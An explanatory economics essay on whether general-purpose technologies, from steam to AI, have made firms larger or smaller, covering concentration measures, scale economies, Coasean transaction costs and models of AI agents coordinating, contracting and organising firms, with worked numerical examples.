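# How General-Purpose Technologies Changed the Size of Firms, and What This Suggests for AI

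## What a general-purpose technology is, and how the size of firms is measured

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity, computers and the internet are the standard examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest candidate. Economists disagree about whether the older four left production in fewer, larger firms or in more, smaller ones.

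Some of that disagreement is about history, but a surprising amount is about what "larger" means. A company's sales can grow while its workforce stays the same size, and it can add workers while its factories shrink.

### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

Economists took the idea of a general-purpose technology from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They define it by three traits, which Jovanovic and Rousseau call pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005). The technology spreads to most sectors, gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes new products and processes easier to invent.

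Steam was the main power source of manufacturing in the century before electricity. Early engines produced only back-and-forth motion; later ones turned shafts, and engineers went on to build railways and steamships around them. Electricity leads on pervasiveness, having spread more evenly than any technology before or since. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that it supplied one percent of the horsepower in the median US manufacturing industry in 1894, and adoption levelled off only around 1929, by which time every branch of manufacturing had taken it up. Computers spread more slowly and less evenly, but they lead on the other two marks, since their price fell at least a hundred times faster than electricity's had and patenting surged more strongly.

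Jovanovic and Rousseau treat the internet as part of information technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, count it separately. In their account, electricity made the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. They also point out that general-purpose technologies start out crude and with few uses. The computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the year.

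Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that most technologies have each of the three characteristics to some degree. The economic historian Alexander Field objects more strongly, noting that the cotton gin had enormous effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tip pen has many purposes but trivial effects. Bekar and colleagues respond by adding the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. A pencil can do most of what a felt-tip pen does, but nothing can replace electricity in a computer.

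Field's other doubt, which matters more here, is whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common for anyone to generalise across them. Bekar and colleagues reply that all three share the defining characteristics and that the category has proved useful in models of economic growth. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it does not show that the three had similar effects on companies. Bekar and colleagues insist on keeping economic effects out of the definition. They argue that lasers meet their criteria even though they fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. By the same reasoning, the definition implies no direction for firm size, and different general-purpose technologies could have affected it differently.

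### Firms, establishments and an economy of eleven companies

An establishment is a single physical location of a business, such as a factory or a shop. The Census Bureau (2026) defines a firm as an organisation of one or more establishments under the same owner. Most firms have only one. In 2012 the United States had about 4.98 million private non-farm firms with employees and 6.59 million establishments, or roughly 1.3 establishments per firm.

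Most economists who write about company size use "firm" to mean the whole company. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* calls the whole company an "enterprise" and uses "firm" for a company's establishments within one industry and one area, so a company with a bakery and a trucking depot can count as two firms.

A made-up economy helps keep the measures apart. It has eleven firms, each with one plant. The leader has sales of 40 and employs 40 people. Each of its ten rivals has sales of 6 and employs 6 people. Total sales and total employment are both 100, so each firm's figures are also its percentage shares. Then customers move to the leader, perhaps because it has used a new technology better. Its sales rise to 70, each rival's fall to 3, and no firm hires or fires anyone. Later the leader moves its 40 workers from one plant into four.

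| Measure | At the start | After the leader's sales rise | After the leader splits its plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of sales | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Four-firm ratio (sales) | 58% | 79% | 79% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (sales) | 1,960 | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Leader's share of employment | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average workers per firm | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Average workers per establishment | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.1 |

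Average size is a total divided by a count, so 100 workers in 11 firms average 9.1 workers per firm. Average employment per firm stays at 9.1 throughout because neither the workforce nor the number of firms has changed. Average sales per firm also stay at 9.1, even though ten of the eleven firms have lost half their sales. Average plant size falls from 9.1 to 7.1 workers because the same 100 people now work at 14 sites, although no firm employs fewer people.

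The average number of workers per firm equals the average number of workers per establishment multiplied by the average number of establishments per firm, so a firm can grow by enlarging its sites or by adding more of them. *Firm Growth through New Establishments* (Hyatt, Mukoyama and Sager, 2022) finds that average firm size in the US rose between 1990 and 2014 mainly because firms, and very large ones in particular, added establishments. Most of that growth therefore does not show up in average establishment size.

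### Measures of concentration

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most of the sales, assets or employment in an industry or economy. The simplest measure is a top share, the fraction held by the largest firms. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) mostly uses the shares of the largest 1% and 0.1% of corporations, and finds that US production has been growing more concentrated for a century.

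Tiny new firms can raise the share of sales held by a top percentage of firms. The largest tenth of the eleven firms is roughly the leader alone, with 40% of sales at the start. If nine people then open one-person businesses that sell almost nothing, there are twenty firms, and the largest tenth is two firms with 46% of sales, though no existing firm has sold more. To guard against this, Kwon and colleagues also measure the top 1% relative to the top 10%, and they find the same trend.

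The alternative is to measure the combined share of a fixed number of firms. The four-firm ratio uses the four largest, and US census statistics also give figures for the largest 8, 20 and 50. In the eleven-firm economy the ratio starts at 58% (40 + 6 + 6 + 6), and newcomers barely affect it. But four firms are a large part of one industry and a negligible part of another, so it is hard to compare industries with each other or with the whole economy.

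The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. At the start, the index is 40² + 10 × 6² = 1,960. After the sales shift, it is 70² + 10 × 3² = 4,990. The index approaches zero when a market has very many small firms and reaches 10,000 when it has only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is more intuitive. The eleven firms are equivalent to about five equal-sized firms at the start and about two after the shift.

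According to ProMarket (2024), Albert Hirschman and Orris Herfindahl developed the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) independently. Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study trade patterns, and Herfindahl applied it to the US steel industry in a 1950 dissertation. Squaring market shares gives extra weight to the biggest firms, which is the main reason to prefer the index to a four-firm ratio. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for an HHI of 2,600. If the shares were 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, the four-firm ratio would still be 100 percent, but the HHI would be 9,412.

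### Many tiny firms and a long upper tail

Real economies are far more lopsided than the made-up one. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, lists 36.2 million US businesses with fewer than 500 employees in 2022, 82.3% of which had no employees, and 21,041 larger ones. The larger ones made up under 0.06% of all firms but had 54% of private-sector employees and 65% of receipts, so sales were more concentrated than jobs.

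Averages describe a distribution like this poorly. Those figures give an average of about 21 workers per firm among firms with employees, but fewer than 4 among all firms. The number of businesses without employees also nearly doubled between 1997 and 2022, which would lower the second average even if no existing company had changed.

Economists often describe firm sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which the proportion of firms of size *s* or more is (*s*₀/*s*)^α, where *s*₀ is the smallest size and α sets how quickly large firms become rare. When α is 1, which is known as Zipf's law, a tenfold increase in *s* cuts that proportion to a tenth. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, estimated α for all US firms in 1997 as 1.008 by employees and 1.039 by revenue. There were 14,903 firms with 365 to 1,093 employees, 4,909 in the next band, which is three times as wide, and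 1,657 in the band after that, so the number of firms falls to about a third with each tripling of size.

Zipf's law breaks down among small firms. Axtell's data include 1.6 million firms with two to four employees and 1.3 million with five to thirteen, but a strict Zipf's law implies more than twice as many firms in the first group as in the second. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, used confidential census records of individual firms and a stricter statistical method. They found that a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, fitted better than a Pareto curve even far up the tail, and that a combination of the two fitted better still. They argue that regressions like Axtell's are poor at distinguishing the two curves. Their published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), reaches the same conclusion.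 In Brazil, Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size*, found Zipf's law a very good approximation for every year from 1996 to 2020, though a lognormal sometimes fitted better.

"Roughly Pareto" is therefore about as much as the evidence supports. The exact curve matters to economic modelers, but the long upper tail matters more for the history of firm size, and nobody in this dispute denies that it exists. As Axtell (2006) observes in *Firm Sizes*, a tail that long makes it difficult to say what a "typical" firm is, and a handful of giants can change the total while almost every other firm stays as it was.

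### Concentration is not market power

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above its costs. It is usually measured by the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. Kwon and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about market power from their century of data. They cite a review by the economist Chad Syverson, who found that higher concentration can accompany either more or less competition.

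In the example of the eleven firms, suppose each of the ten rivals was originally the only seller in its own town, and the leader gained sales by starting to deliver to all ten. It takes sales of 3 in each town and leaves the local firm with 3. The national HHI rises from 1,960 to 4,990, but the HHI in each of those towns falls from 10,000 to 5,000, and buyers there have two sellers instead of one. The national figures would be the same if all eleven firms had competed everywhere and the leader had won its extra sales by locking rivals out of the shops. Kwon and colleagues note that as large firms expand into more markets, concentration in a given product or place may fall while concentration across the whole economy rises.

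### Which measure, and which firms

Sales records for the eleven firms would show a dramatic rise in concentration, while a census of plants would show workplaces getting smaller. Both findings would be correct, but they would appear to contradict each other if a report simply called both "business size". Even measures based on sales can differ. The US census figures split a company that operates in several industries among those industries, whereas the tax statistics that Kwon and colleagues use keep it whole and assign it to its largest line of business. The available data also often limit which measure researchers can use. Kwon and colleagues consider it hard to build reliable economy-wide measures of US concentration before 1918, so research on steam and early electricity relies heavily on factory data.

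Concentration among the firms that use a technology can also differ from concentration among the firms that make it. All eleven firms here use the new technology, and none of them makes it. If they buy it from a twelfth firm that is the only seller, the market for the technology has an HHI of 10,000, whatever happens among the eleven. Dozens of competing engine builders could also supply an industry that one manufacturer dominates.

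The line between users and suppliers can also move. A steam-powered factory typically ran its own engine, which drove its machines through a central shaft. Once central power stations existed (Thomas Edison opened a large one at Pearl Street in New York in 1882), a factory could buy its power from another company instead. In AI, users and suppliers are already sharply divided. A few companies, called frontier developers, train models at or close to the highest capability available, and many other companies use those models. A five-person law office can rent a model that it could never have trained, so AI could increase the number of small firms that use it while a very small number of companies train the models.

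## The view that new technologies favour large firms

Many economists have thought that new technologies usually benefit large firms more than small ones. This view, called scale bias, implies that each general-purpose technology should increase the largest companies' share of sales. Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that firms compete by making their goods cheaper, which depends on producing at a larger scale, so the minimum capital needed to run a business keeps rising. Lenin went further and, as Kwon and colleagues recount, thought economies of scale were strong enough for one giant firm to run the whole Soviet Union.

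The modern case is more modest. It rests on several mechanisms, which are worth distinguishing because a technology may trigger one without the others and because they affect factories and jobs differently.

### Spreading a fixed cost

Alfred Marshall's *Industrial Organization, Continued. Production on a Large Scale*, a chapter of *Principles of Economics* (1890), describes a small manufacturer who knows that a special machine would do a job better and more cheaply but, unlike a large factory, cannot find enough work to keep it running. Small manufacturers face the same difficulty with new processes, because successful experiments have to pay for failed ones. Marshall concluded that the growing variety and expense of machinery "presses hard on the small manufacturer everywhere".

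If a firm pays a fixed cost F and a marginal cost c for each unit, its average cost at q units is F/q + c. With F = 100 and c = 5, average cost is 15 at 10 units and 6 at 100 units. Suppose the firm can install software that adds 50 to F and cuts c to 4.

| Units made | Average cost without the software | Average cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.00 | 19.00 |
| 50 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 100 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
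| 1,000 | 5.10 | 4.15 |

Suppose a piece of software costs 50 and saves 1 on each unit a firm makes. It saves money only for firms that make more than 50 units. Even a well-managed firm that makes 10 units should turn it down, and must then compete with larger rivals whose costs have fallen.

De Ridder (2024) argues in *Market power and innovation in the intangible economy* that software shifts firms' costs from marginal to fixed. Software is an intangible input, one with no physical form, and a firm that has paid for it can use it to produce another unit of output at almost no extra cost. De Ridder estimates that fixed costs rose from 13% to 23% of total costs among listed US firms between 1979 and 2015, and from 9% to 14% among French firms between 1994 and 2016. Kwon and colleagues find that US industries with higher fixed operating costs tend to be more concentrated, though they acknowledge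 that the cause of concentration is hard to identify.

### How much one management can supervise

If average cost always falls with output, it is hard to see why one firm does not take over each industry. Rasmusen (1990) notes that economists have usually explained this by assuming that large firms are harder to manage. On that assumption, a technology that makes management easier should let firms grow.

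Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, built a theory on this limit. In his model, people differ in managerial talent, and these differences determine who manages, who works for others, and how much labour and capital each manager controls. As the economist Luis Garicano explains, a firm in this model is one manager plus the workers and capital under her. Her talent makes all of them more productive, so more talented managers run larger firms.

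A simplified version of the model without capital shows what happens when supervision gets easier. Let output be z × n^γ, where z is the manager's talent, n is the number of workers, and γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when supervision is easier. She hires until one more worker adds only as much as the wage w, which gives n = (γz/w)^(1/(1−γ)). If γ is 1/2, a manager with twice another's talent employs four times as many people. If a new technology raises γ to 2/3, the ratio rises to eight.

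*The Firm Size Distribution across Countries and Skill-Biased Change in Entrepreneurial Technology* (Poschke, 2014) extends Lucas's model to explain why owners of small firms close them. A shopkeeper who installs bar-code scanners gets automatic stock control but has to run a computer system. Some owners do this easily and others fall behind. The better firms expand and bid up wages, until the weakest owners can earn more as employees and close their firms. Poschke's data from more than 30 countries are consistent with this explanation, since average firm size and the spread of sizes both rise with income per head. Poschke (2018) attributes about half of the variation across countries in those two measures to technical change. A paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) similarly finds that the upper tail of the size distribution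 thickens as countries develop.

Loss of control limits the size of hierarchies. *The Headless Firm* (2026) uses a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which each layer of management passes on only a fraction β of the control it receives. If β is 0.9, about 73% of control remains after three layers. If better monitoring raises β to 0.95, about the same share remains after six. When each manager oversees ten people, three layers are enough for 1,000 workers and six are enough for a million.

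*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI will let firms grow without limit. In its model, AI agents take over routine coordination, but some decisions still need a person. If those decisions take at least 2% of a manager's time for each subordinate, no manager can oversee more than 50 people, however good the agents become.

Alfred Chandler's history of American business, *The Visible Hand* (1977), credits the managerial hierarchy with making large firms possible. As the volume of economic activity grew, he argued, salaried managers could coordinate several units inside one company more cheaply than the market could coordinate separate companies. Once in place, the hierarchy let the company outlast its founders. Langlois (2003) replied that, a quarter of a century after Chandler wrote, the large integrated firm no longer dominated. This is compatible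 with Chandler's argument, because he made the advantage of managers depend on conditions that can change back.

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019) argue in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* that cheaper computing favours large firms. Firms become harder to organise as they grow, and information technology (IT) offsets some of the difficulty, so large firms devote a larger share of their spending to it. When IT gets cheaper, large firms gain the most, cut their prices and take market share.

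### Copying a routine to new sites

Marshall noticed that a firm with a lot of capital often preferred many small shops to one large one. Central management did the buying and held the reserve stock, so each branch manager could concentrate on customers.

The earlier software example shows why this can work. A shop selling 10 units should not buy the software. A company with six such shops sells 60 units, so the software saves it 60 and costs 50, although each shop is as small as before. De Ridder cites work by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg that explains growing concentration in services this way, with firms paying for software once and using it in many local markets. Walmart is a familiar example. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) cites its investments in tracking supplies and stock, which smaller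 competitors arguably could not have afforded.

A firm can also use the same know-how for several products. Jovanovic (1993) extends Lucas's model to include this, so that one management's knowledge serves several product lines. In the model in Keskin's *Firm Scope and Innovation* (2026), diversified firms have increasing returns because their intangibles move freely between products, but this makes it harder for competitors to enter and slows growth across the economy.

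### Buyers who compare offers

Autor and colleagues are best known for a mechanism that does not require any firm's costs to change. Firms differ in productivity, and the most productive sell at lower prices. If buyers cannot easily compare offers, less productive firms survive anyway. When comparison gets easier, for instance because prices are on the internet, sales move to the firms with the best offers. The least productive firms shrink or close, leaving an industry of "superstar" firms.

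When buyers switch easily between sellers, a small price advantage can win a much larger share of sales. Suppose one of two sellers is 10% cheaper. The cheaper seller gets 55% of sales if the elasticity of substitution between them (a measure of how readily buyers switch) is 3, and 72% if it is 10.

In the model, more competition therefore produces more concentration. Autor and colleagues say that similar results could come from network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it, or from barriers that keep new firms out.

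### Firms that use software unequally well

Two firms of the same size may get very different results from the same software. De Ridder cites research showing that American-owned workplaces in Europe gained more from IT than others did, and that workplaces improved after American firms took them over. The ability to use IT well therefore seems to belong to the company that owns the workplace.

In De Ridder's model, a firm can cut its marginal cost from w, the wage, to sw by spending wφ(s^−θ − 1) on intangibles. φ is lower for firms that use software well, and θ sets how steeply the cost of further cuts rises. If w and θ are both 1, a firm with a φ of 0.1 must spend 0.1 to halve its marginal cost, while a firm with a φ of 0.4 must spend 0.4.

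An entrant with a better product normally displaces the incumbent, but an incumbent that is good with software can undercut the entrant on price. If the incumbent breaks even at a price of 1 and the entrant at 1.20, the entrant's product must be more than 20% better to succeed. Products that fall short never reach the market, so nobody builds on them. In De Ridder's US estimates, growth speeds up for eight years as the efficient firms expand, then settles 0.3 percentage points below where it started.

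The whole effect depends on some firms being better than others at using software. In the same model, a shift towards software would raise growth if most firms were about equally good at using it.

### Growing markets and rented machines

The fixed-cost argument ignores the size of the market. Suppose firms sell each unit for 1 more than its marginal cost. With a fixed cost of 100, each firm must sell 100 units to break even, so a market of 1,000 units has room for ten firms. If the fixed cost rises to 150, there is room for only six. But if the market also grows to 1,500 units, there is room for ten again.

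Defenders of the view can answer that firms raise their fixed costs as the market grows. In De Ridder's model, a firm spends more on intangibles when demand for its product is higher relative to wages. In data compiled by Kwon and colleagues, the US industries where concentration rose most also tended to grow faster in output. Growth evidently did not undo concentration in those industries, although we cannot tell from the correlation whether rising fixed costs caused either one.

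Marshall had two other reasons to doubt that new technologies favour large firms. In cotton spinning, a moderate-sized factory could already keep the best machines busy, so a larger one was only several factories under one roof. In other trades, a firm might double its output cheaply but could win new customers only slowly. The internet has presumably made winning customers faster in many trades.

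The objection that small firms can rent the software is harder to answer. Suppose a supplier charges 0.60 for each unit made with the software, instead of 50 for the program. The firm making 10 units now saves 0.40 a unit, and its average cost falls from 15 to 14.60. The firm making 100 units still saves more by buying. Before the software existed, the small firm's average cost was 9 higher than the large firm's. The gap grows to 9.50 if only the large firm has the software, but only to 9.10 if the small firm can rent it.

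Renting helps in this way only if the charge varies with use. A monthly subscription is still a fixed cost because it does not change with the firm's monthly output, and De Ridder's model treats intangible spending as a recurring fixed cost for a similar reason. A company may also have to adapt what it rents, which takes staff and time however little it produces. Marshall made a similar distinction between cotton and farming, where machine makers devised most improvements and sold them to anybody, and chemicals and watchmaking, where manufacturers devised their own. Technologies of the second sort, which firms build around their own operations, are much more likely to favour large firms than power or computing that firms can buy by the hour.

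### What the view predicts

All the mechanisms predict that the largest firms will gain sales. They disagree about nearly everything else.

| Mechanism | Plants | Firms | Largest firms' share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of machinery | Larger | Fewer and larger | Rises, but less if machines replace workers |
| Easier supervision | Larger or more numerous | Larger, with fewer small owners | Rises about as much as their share of sales |
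| Copied routines | More per firm, not necessarily larger | Larger, spread over more places | Rises as they open sites |
| Easier comparison by buyers | No clear prediction | The least productive close | Rises less than their share of sales |

The employment column depends on how each model relates payroll to firm size. In the stripped-down version of Lucas's model, every manager spends the same fraction γ of output on wages, so employment is proportional to sales. In the superstar model, payroll as a share of value added is a constant divided by the firm's markup, so it is lower in larger firms, which have higher markups. A leader with a markup of 1.5 spends a fifth less on wages per dollar of value added than a rival with a markup of 1.2. Autor and colleagues use the phrase "scale without mass" for large market shares won with relatively few workers.

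Evidence that factories shrank would therefore weaken Marshall's account of machinery, but not the argument that technology helps companies grow by opening branches. If large firms' share of employment stayed flat, that would count against the supervision explanation but not the superstar one. Every version of the view would be weakened if the largest firms' share of sales fell in the industries that adopted a technology most heavily.

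## The view that cheaper coordination favours small firms

A furniture maker can employ its own drivers or pay a haulier for each delivery, and its size depends partly on which it chooses. Arguments for scale bias mostly concern how cheaply large and small firms can do a given set of tasks, whereas the rival view concerns which tasks firms choose to do themselves. If technology makes it cheaper to find, hire and check outside suppliers, firms will outsource more of their work and should become smaller and more numerous.

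### Why firms exist at all

The theory behind this view comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Economists of his time held that prices moved resources to wherever they were worth most. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker inside a firm changes departments because a manager tells him to. If prices coordinate production so well, why do firms pay managers to do it?

Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. A buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer does not yet know what work will be needed. For example, a hotel that wants a handyman for a year cannot list every repair in advance.

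Managing people also costs money, and it tends to get harder as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Easier supervision, which lets one manager run more people, lowers only the cost of organising work inside the firm.

Coase measured a firm's size by the transactions it organises. A supermarket that stops baking bread and buys it from a bakery becomes smaller in this sense, even if it sells as many loaves as before.

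Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to enlarge firms because they make it cheaper to manage people at a distance. In a footnote, he added that most inventions change both the cost of managing and the cost of using markets, and that if the telephone cuts the cost of using markets by more, firms will shrink. Much of the later dispute is about which cost falls more.

### The electronic-markets argument

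In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986; full article in *Communications of the ACM*, 1987), Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted that information technology would move work out of firms and into markets. Outside suppliers usually produce more cheaply than a firm can in-house, because they share their equipment and staff among many customers. But buying takes more coordination than making, because a buyer has to gather information about possible suppliers and guard against dishonest ones. Computers cut the cost of coordination for both, and they argued that this should favour markets because coordination is the one cost on which markets do worse.

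Suppose a firm can make a part for 100 or buy it for 90. Coordination adds 10 to the cost of making it and 30 to the cost of buying it.

| Coordination costs | Total cost of making | Total cost of buying | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for making, 30 for buying | 110 | 120 | Making |
| Both halved | 105 | 105 | Neither |
| Both cut by 80% | 102 | 96 | Buying |
| 1 for making, 20 for buying | 101 | 110 | Making |

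Buying the part is cheaper than making it when the saving in production (here 10) exceeds the extra cost of coordination (at first 20). If technology cuts both coordination costs by the same percentage, buying becomes cheaper once the cut exceeds 50%. In the last row, the cost of management has fallen by 90% and the cost of contracting by only a third, so the firm still makes the part.

The argument also depends on outside suppliers having lower production costs. If the firm could make the part itself for 90, an equal percentage cut in both coordination costs would never make it switch to buying. A supplier with lower costs may well be a big company. When a firm closes its payroll office and hires a payroll company, the firm shrinks but the payroll company grows. Cheaper coordination therefore favours small firms only if they can win the outsourced work.

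As early evidence, Malone and colleagues cited computerised airline reservations, which had raised travel agents' share of bookings from 35% to 70%. This was a large shift from airlines' own sales departments to outside sellers, but it covers only one task in one industry. They expected firms to keep some work in-house where a product is tailored to one customer or hard to describe. They thought technology would help markets there too, because flexible manufacturing makes tailoring cheaper and electronic links make complicated descriptions easier to send.

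### The telegraph as a precedent

The telegraph had already made long-distance communication cheaper in the nineteenth century. Yates (1986), in *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*, found that it strengthened markets in some American industries and large firms in others. By 1851, seven years after the first line opened, wires connected the whole country east of the Mississippi. A ten-word message between Chicago and New York cost $2.05 in 1869 and later 50 cents.

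Traders used the telegraph to build national exchanges for wheat and company shares, which are easy to describe in a few standard words and which many different buyers want. The meatpackers Swift and Armour used the telegraph to run their own distribution, coordinating shipments of refrigerated meat that had to get from midwestern slaughterhouses to eastern cities before it spoiled.

Yates gives a second reason why the telegraph could favour firms: it widened the area over which people traded, so buyers had more possible suppliers to contact and compare. The cost of running a firm grows much more slowly as the market widens. Yates judges that the telegraph's influence in favour of markets was ultimately weaker than the combined forces pushing firms to grow and integrate. Those forces included railways and mass production, so we cannot tell from the outcome what the telegraph would have done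 alone. Still, much cheaper communication can coincide with the rise of very large companies.

### AI agents that search, negotiate and contract

Malone and colleagues imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would compare flights according to a traveller's preferences. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), argue that AI can now supply much more general agents. They use "AI agent" to mean software that uses tools and makes transactions on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions.

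Shahidi and colleagues' central claim is that using a market means learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies, and that AI agents could do all of this at very low marginal cost. An agent can ask for many quotes at once, and it can bargain for longer than a person would because its time costs only computing. For example, an agent might start negotiating a holiday rental for summer 2027 in January 2026. Once agents do such work well, the researchers expect "significant shifts" in what firms make and what they buy. They do not say whether firms will make more or buy more, and most of the chapter concerns consumers, so the prediction that firms will shrink is an inference from the chapter.

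*Going Headless?* (2026) draws that inference for companies that sell complete AI products to, for example, law firms and accountants. Customers have bought these bundles because assembling the components themselves would have cost more than the bundle's extra price. When an agent can do the assembly, customers will pay less for the parts it can assemble cheaply. *The Headless Firm* adds that knowledge now goes out of date faster, which makes it more expensive for a company to keep a wide range of skills in-house.

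Shahidi and colleagues name two frictions that could undo part of the gain. One is congestion. If AI lets people apply for jobs with tailored cover letters and almost no effort, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Suppliers could likewise receive far more requests for quotes. Suppose answering a request costs a supplier 0.2. When buyers ask five suppliers each, a supplier answers five requests for every sale, at a cost of 1. When buyers' agents ask fifty, the cost is 10 per sale. Suppliers would have to recover the extra 9, so the price of the part would rise from 90 to 99. In the third row of the table, buying would then cost 105 against 102 for making, and the firm would go back to making the part. Suppliers could use their own agents to answer requests. If that cut the cost of an answer to 0.04, the price would rise only to 91 and buying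 would still be cheaper.

The other friction is price obfuscation, where sellers deliberately make their prices hard to compare. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that firms may respond to more capable buyers with more sophisticated obfuscation. Agents could also sustain price differences by matching buyers with products that suit them better, since those buyers would have less reason to switch. Both effects make the fall in search costs smaller than the price of computing alone would imply, but neither cancels it.

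### If AI makes management cheaper still

Critics of this view worry most about the last row of the table, in which management gets cheaper faster than contracting. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the traditional limits on firm size come from human traits. People can pass on only so much information, and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can, at least in principle, design them not to shirk. If agents also carry what they learn in one industry into another, a few firms could spread across many industries.

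*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, turns this into a model. It separates an agent's skill at tasks from its ability to work with others. Adding workers lets a firm divide its work more finely, but it also gives everyone more colleagues to deal with. In the paper's example economy, output per worker peaks when the number of workers is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, where y is the firm's average coordination ability.

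| Coordination ability (y) | Most productive size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Skill at tasks does not appear in the formula, so better coders and writers raise output at every size without changing the best size. If AI pushes y past 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market big enough to absorb its output. Smaller markets can still support human firms. Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. They also describe a path on which firms first shrink, as one manager gets more done with AI agents, then jump in size once coordination passes the threshold. On this path, firms later shrink again as fewer agents can supply the whole market.

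They think today's AI is still fairly poor at coordinating. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 credited coordination between agents with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. The technology is changing fast, so both figures may soon be out of date, and neither compares agents inside one firm with agents that work for different firms.

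If two companies rent the same model, their agents could exchange files as easily as two agents in one company. But because the companies have different owners, each would keep some information to itself and try to gain at the other's expense. A technology that only improves communication should therefore help markets about as much as it helps firms, while one that removes conflicts of interest among a single firm's agents favours the firm.

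### Being held to ransom

The oldest objection to the electronic-markets argument is also about conflicts of interest. Suppose a supplier must pay 40 for a mould that fits only one carmaker's part, and then 50 to produce the parts. The two agree on a price of 95. Once the supplier has bought the mould, the carmaker can offer 55 instead. The supplier loses 35 by accepting and 40 by refusing, so it accepts. A supplier who expects this won't buy the mould, even if the parts are worth far more to the carmaker than their total cost of 90.

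Economists call this hold-up, and cheaper communication does not prevent it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) traces the theory through the work of Oliver Williamson and that of Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. In Williamson's account, firms bring a task in-house when investments are specialised and contracts cannot cover every hazard. A contract that fixed the price permanently would protect the supplier, but real contracts have gaps, for example when the design changes or the carmaker needs fewer parts than it expected. In Grossman and Hart's account, whoever owns the mould decides everything the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore determines who will risk investing, which gives the carmaker a reason to buy the mould or make the part itself.

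Malone and colleagues replied that technology makes investments less specialised. If flexible machinery cut the cost of retooling from 40 to 4, the supplier would have only 4 to lose. This argument works well for machined parts but less well for data. *The Headless Firm* concedes that companies will keep the systems that store their essential records tightly integrated, because switching is so costly.

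Many purchases involve no specialised investment. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) reports broad support for the prediction that firms build software specific to their own needs and buy generic software, although other factors, such as how mature the vendors are, also matter. Hold-up therefore limits how much work will leave firms, but it need not keep all work inside them.

A more ambitious reply is that AI agents will write fuller contracts and enforce them more cheaply, which would close the gaps that make hold-up possible. But agents also bring new gaps. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can fully specify what an agent should do, so its instructions are themselves an incomplete contract. Agents also have no legal identity, so a wronged party cannot sue them. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides on *The Coasean Singularity?*, predict that if buyers could escape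 their commitments by blaming an agent, nobody would let them use one. Someone also has to take responsibility for the work itself, and *Redrawing the AI Map* argues that comparing the costs of making and buying leaves this out. For a tax return or a safety inspection, taking responsibility for the result may be most of the cost of contracting, so the 20 in the table's last row is plausible.

### Small sellers on a large platform

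Small firms may also need a large one to reach their customers. If a thousand sellers each have sales of 100 through one platform and pay it 15%, the platform takes in 15,000, 150 times each seller's sales. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that buyers bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent may work better on its site, but it can steer buyers towards products the platform prefers and make it harder for them to leave. Platforms can also shut out the agents that buyers bring.

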